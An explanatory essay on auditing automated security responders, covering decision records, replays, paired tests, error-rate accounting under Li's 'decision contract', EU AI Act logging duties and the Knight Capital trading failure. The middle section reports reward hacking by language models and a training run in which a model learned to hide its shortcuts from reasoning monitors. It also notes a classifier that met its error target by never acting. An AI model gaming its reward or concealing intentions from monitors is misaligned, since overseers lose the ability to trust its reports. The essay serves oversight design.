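If two hospitals patch the same server at different times, the dates alone don't show whether the cause is different scanners, different tolerances for risk, or a fault in one of their systems. A reviewer at a single hospital has the same difficulty when one alert leads the responder to isolate one machine and leave another connected. To tell whether the hospital wanted that difference or the responder made a mistake, the reviewer has to see how the system reached each decision.

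### What a record needs

A reviewer has to be able to work out the decision again, so the record must contain every value that went into it. For the original alert, with a 70 percent chance of an attack on each machine, the two records might look like this (the approvers and the version number are invented):

| | Test machine | Medication server |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unfamiliar program contacted an outside address at 3:12 | The same |
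| Belief | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Context used | Type: test machine | Type: medication server |
| Policy version | 12 | 12 |
| Costs applied (needless isolation, missed attack, escalation) | 1, 10, 5 | 50, 50, 5 |
| Resulting rule | Isolate above 0.09 | Page the duty manager between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Approved by | Head of the test laboratory | Nursing director and head of security |
| Action | Isolated the machine | Paged the duty manager |

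The event, the belief and the policy version match. The penalties differ because the machines differ, and named people approved both sets, so this is a policy difference. A reviewer who thinks a penalty of 50 is too high for a needless isolation can raise this with the nursing director.

Suppose the responder had isolated the medication server. If the record lists the server's type as "test machine", someone forgot to change a label. If the type is right but the costs are 1, 10 and 5, the policy file is wrong. If everything in the record down to the rule is right, the software failed to follow the rule. Each fault needs a different repair, and an auditor who saw only the action could not tell which one had occurred.

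The record has to store the values the system used at the time, not just a link to the hospital's list of machines. If someone corrects the label the next morning, the link will show the correct type, and the reviewer will blame the software for ignoring a rule when the label was at fault. For the same reason, a record of an agent's decision should include the text the agent was working from. Summer Yue's instruction to wait was still in her chat history after compaction had removed it from the agent's working text. When the system escalates an alert to a manager, the record should also include the manager's answer and the description of the alert the manager was given, since that description may have been misleading.

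### Replays, paired tests and inferred costs

With such records, a program can replay past events under a changed policy. Suppose the managers consider raising the cost of a missed attack on the medication server from 50 to 100. The range for paging the duty manager would widen from 0.1–0.9 to 0.05–0.9. The program can list every alert from the past year that fell between 0.05 and 0.1. Sixty such alerts would mean about one more page a week, which managers can judge much more easily than a cost of 100.

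A replay can't show what would have happened after a different decision. If the responder would have paged the manager, the old records don't include the manager's reply. If it would have cut off an attacker, the records still include the next ten alerts, which the attacker would not have set off. A replay can also use only recorded facts, so the hospital can't test a staffing rule if nobody recorded how many staff were on duty. If a language model makes the decisions, they may vary even when the policy stays the same, so the hospital should replay the old policy first to see how many decisions change anyway.

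A paired test gives the system the same alert twice, with one context value changed. ParanoiaEval did this with pairs of coding tasks. Changing the machine's type from "test machine" to "medication server" should change the response, but changing its serial number should not. The earlier example, with four facts that can each take three values, has 81 cases and 324 pairs that differ in only one fact. A program can test every pair, but someone has to decide whether the response should change in each one.

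The test can also miss an error if it uses the wrong probability. A responder that wrongly applied a threshold of 0.5 to the test machine would still isolate it at 0.7 and page the manager about the server, so the pair would look right. The error would appear only at probabilities between 0.09 and 0.5.

A reviewer can also infer the error costs from the decisions, as Yamin and colleagues did with language models, and compare them with the costs that the managers approved. A simple version of this is enough for a responder with fixed thresholds. If it paged the manager at 0.88 and isolated the medication server at 0.93, its upper limit for paging lies between those values. The escalation formula then puts the implied cost of a page at 7 to 12 percent of the cost of a needless isolation. The approved figure is 5/50, or 10 percent, so the decisions are consistent with the policy.

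This check needs decisions close to the threshold, and there may be few of them. The hospital also has to run it separately for each kind of machine, because pooling the test machines with the medication server would produce costs that nobody approved for either. The check can't detect errors in the detector's probabilities. If the detector doubles every probability, the inferred costs will still match the approved ones while the responder isolates healthy machines. To find this error, the hospital has to investigate a sample of alerts, including some that the responder didn't act on, and count how many were real attacks.

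### A model's own reasons

When a reviewer asks a language model why it made a decision, the answer is weak evidence of the actual reason. The costs that models reported to Yamin and colleagues often did not match their choices, and one of the written reasons in Tsai and Bagdasarian's generated policies described a stricter rule than the code enforced. A reviewer who accepts a fluent explanation may therefore miss a fault that they would have found by recalculating the decision.

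OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had one model read the reasoning another wrote before acting, to look for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly). It found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. But the same research found that training on the reasoning can be dangerous. As Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models under enough pressure to keep bad intentions out of their reasoning learn to hide them.

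Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the model's score depended partly on what it wrote in its reasoning. During training, wording related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop.

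Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving while it was getting worse. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial assistant. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. A hospital should therefore keep the written reasoning and take any admission in it seriously, but not treat the lack of one as a sign that nothing went wrong. It should also ask its supplier whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

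### Where the errors go

The error rate reported in an audit depends on which decisions are included and what counts as correct. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, calls these two choices together a "decision contract". Changing either one can lower the reported error rate without improving any predictions, so a low rate can be misleading even when every record is accurate.

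Suppose a detector names the technique behind each of 1,000 attacks and gets 100 wrong. In 60 of those cases it is unsure and passes the attack to a person. In another 30, the system acts on the wrong answer, but the audit accepts it because it falls in the right broad category. For example, the detector may mistake password guessing for the theft of stored passwords, when both come under "credential access". The audit counts the remaining 10 as errors. Li proves that every wrong prediction must end up in one of these groups:

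wrong predictions = deferred + excused + still counted as errors

100 = 60 + 30 + 10

The audited error rate is therefore 1 percent, although the detector is wrong 10 percent of the time. Passing the 60 to a person helps if that person gets them right, but it takes staff time. The 30 excused errors may still do harm, since password guessing might call for locking one account, while stolen passwords might call for isolating the machine. A detector could get a perfect score on broad categories without ever naming the right technique.

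A system can also meet an error limit by doing nothing. Li's work began with a training run in which one classifier met its target by never acting on an alert, though this did not happen again in 20 retrainings. The error rate across all alerts is the share the system acts on multiplied by the share of those actions that are wrong. A system that acts on 5 percent of alerts and gets every one wrong therefore satisfies a 5 percent limit. Li's remedy is to make the system act on a minimum share of alerts. If it must act on at least 80 percent of alerts and be wrong on at most 5 percent of all alerts, it must handle at least 75 percent of all alerts correctly, and at most 6.25 percent of its actions can be wrong.

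Li tested the method on six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and three collections of recorded attacks. For each combination, Li used 200 labelled alerts to set a threshold. The system named a technique only if exactly one passed the threshold, and otherwise deferred to an analyst. Across four error limits from 1 to 20 percent, 65 of the 72 configurations stayed within their limit on all five random splits of the data. At the 5 percent limit, the systems named the right technique for 83.4 percent of attacks on average.

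That average includes a very poor result. With one collection, the model Gemma-2 9B named the right technique for 6.3 percent of attacks and the wrong one for 3.6 percent, and deferred the rest. It met the 5 percent limit, even though more than a third of the techniques it named were wrong. A minimum action rate of 50 percent would have ruled it out.

The test provides much less evidence about excused errors. In the main experiments, each broad category contained only one technique, so there was nothing to excuse. Li then ran a different classifier on finer labels, and at the 5 percent limit the looser definition excused about 1 alert in 47,425. These results don't suggest that excused errors are common, though the definition allows them. Li also left normal traffic out of the experiments, so they don't cover false alarms, the errors that stop the medication orders needlessly.

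### Duties in law

The law requires some operators to keep records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes being able to interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

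These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The hospital's security responder may fall outside both groups, because under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

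Article 12 also leaves the contents of a log largely open, except for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A log could probably comply without recording the error costs or who approved them.

The US Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to stock exchanges, is much more specific about risk tolerance. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker must set credit and capital limits in advance, for each customer and for itself, and have controls designed to block any order that would exceed them. It must also keep a written description of those controls and regularly review whether they work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

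### Knight Capital

The order describes what happened at Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the code that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete.

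On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. While processing 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

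The eighth server is an unusually clear example of different responses to identical events. A record of the software version behind each order would have identified the server immediately. Knight's technology staff had to look for the cause while the firm was still trading, and they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the trades accumulated in an account that also held positions from other sources.

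Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for that account as a risk limit, but hadn't connected it to any control that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so they probably passed the limit within a second or two. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem, fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already.

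An internal system had also begun emailing a group of staff at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### Whether records improve decisions

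Knight's case supports the common objection that detailed records create an appearance of accountability without improving any decision. The firm had a written limit, a monitoring tool, a stream of error messages and an annual certificate from its chief executive, and it had reviewed its controls. But according to *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (SEC, 2013), that review mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, when it should have considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The hospital's staff could likewise fill in every row of its records without anyone reading them.

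Records can also make decisions worse. A duty manager whose name appears beside every approval may choose whatever is easiest to defend. If a manager approves thirty isolations in a night after thinking about each for a few seconds, the log will still make the oversight look careful.

The objection holds for records that affect nothing. Knight's $2 million limit was such a record, but it would have helped a great deal if the order router had been unable to trade past it. The hospital can get a similar benefit by having the responder read its costs directly from the approved policy file and page someone if the approval is missing. The responder then uses the recorded costs, and an unapproved change can't take effect unnoticed.

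Other parts of the record help only if someone with the authority to change the policy studies them. The hospital can test this by planting a few faulty records each month, such as a medication server labelled as a test machine, and counting how many the reviewers find. It can also count how many labels, costs and rules have changed because of a review. The hospital would learn more about its own reviews from these counts than from Knight's example, because one firm that became famous for failing can't show how often good records prevent a loss. If the reviewers miss most of the planted faults, the hospital should shorten the records or give the reviewers more time before adding another field.
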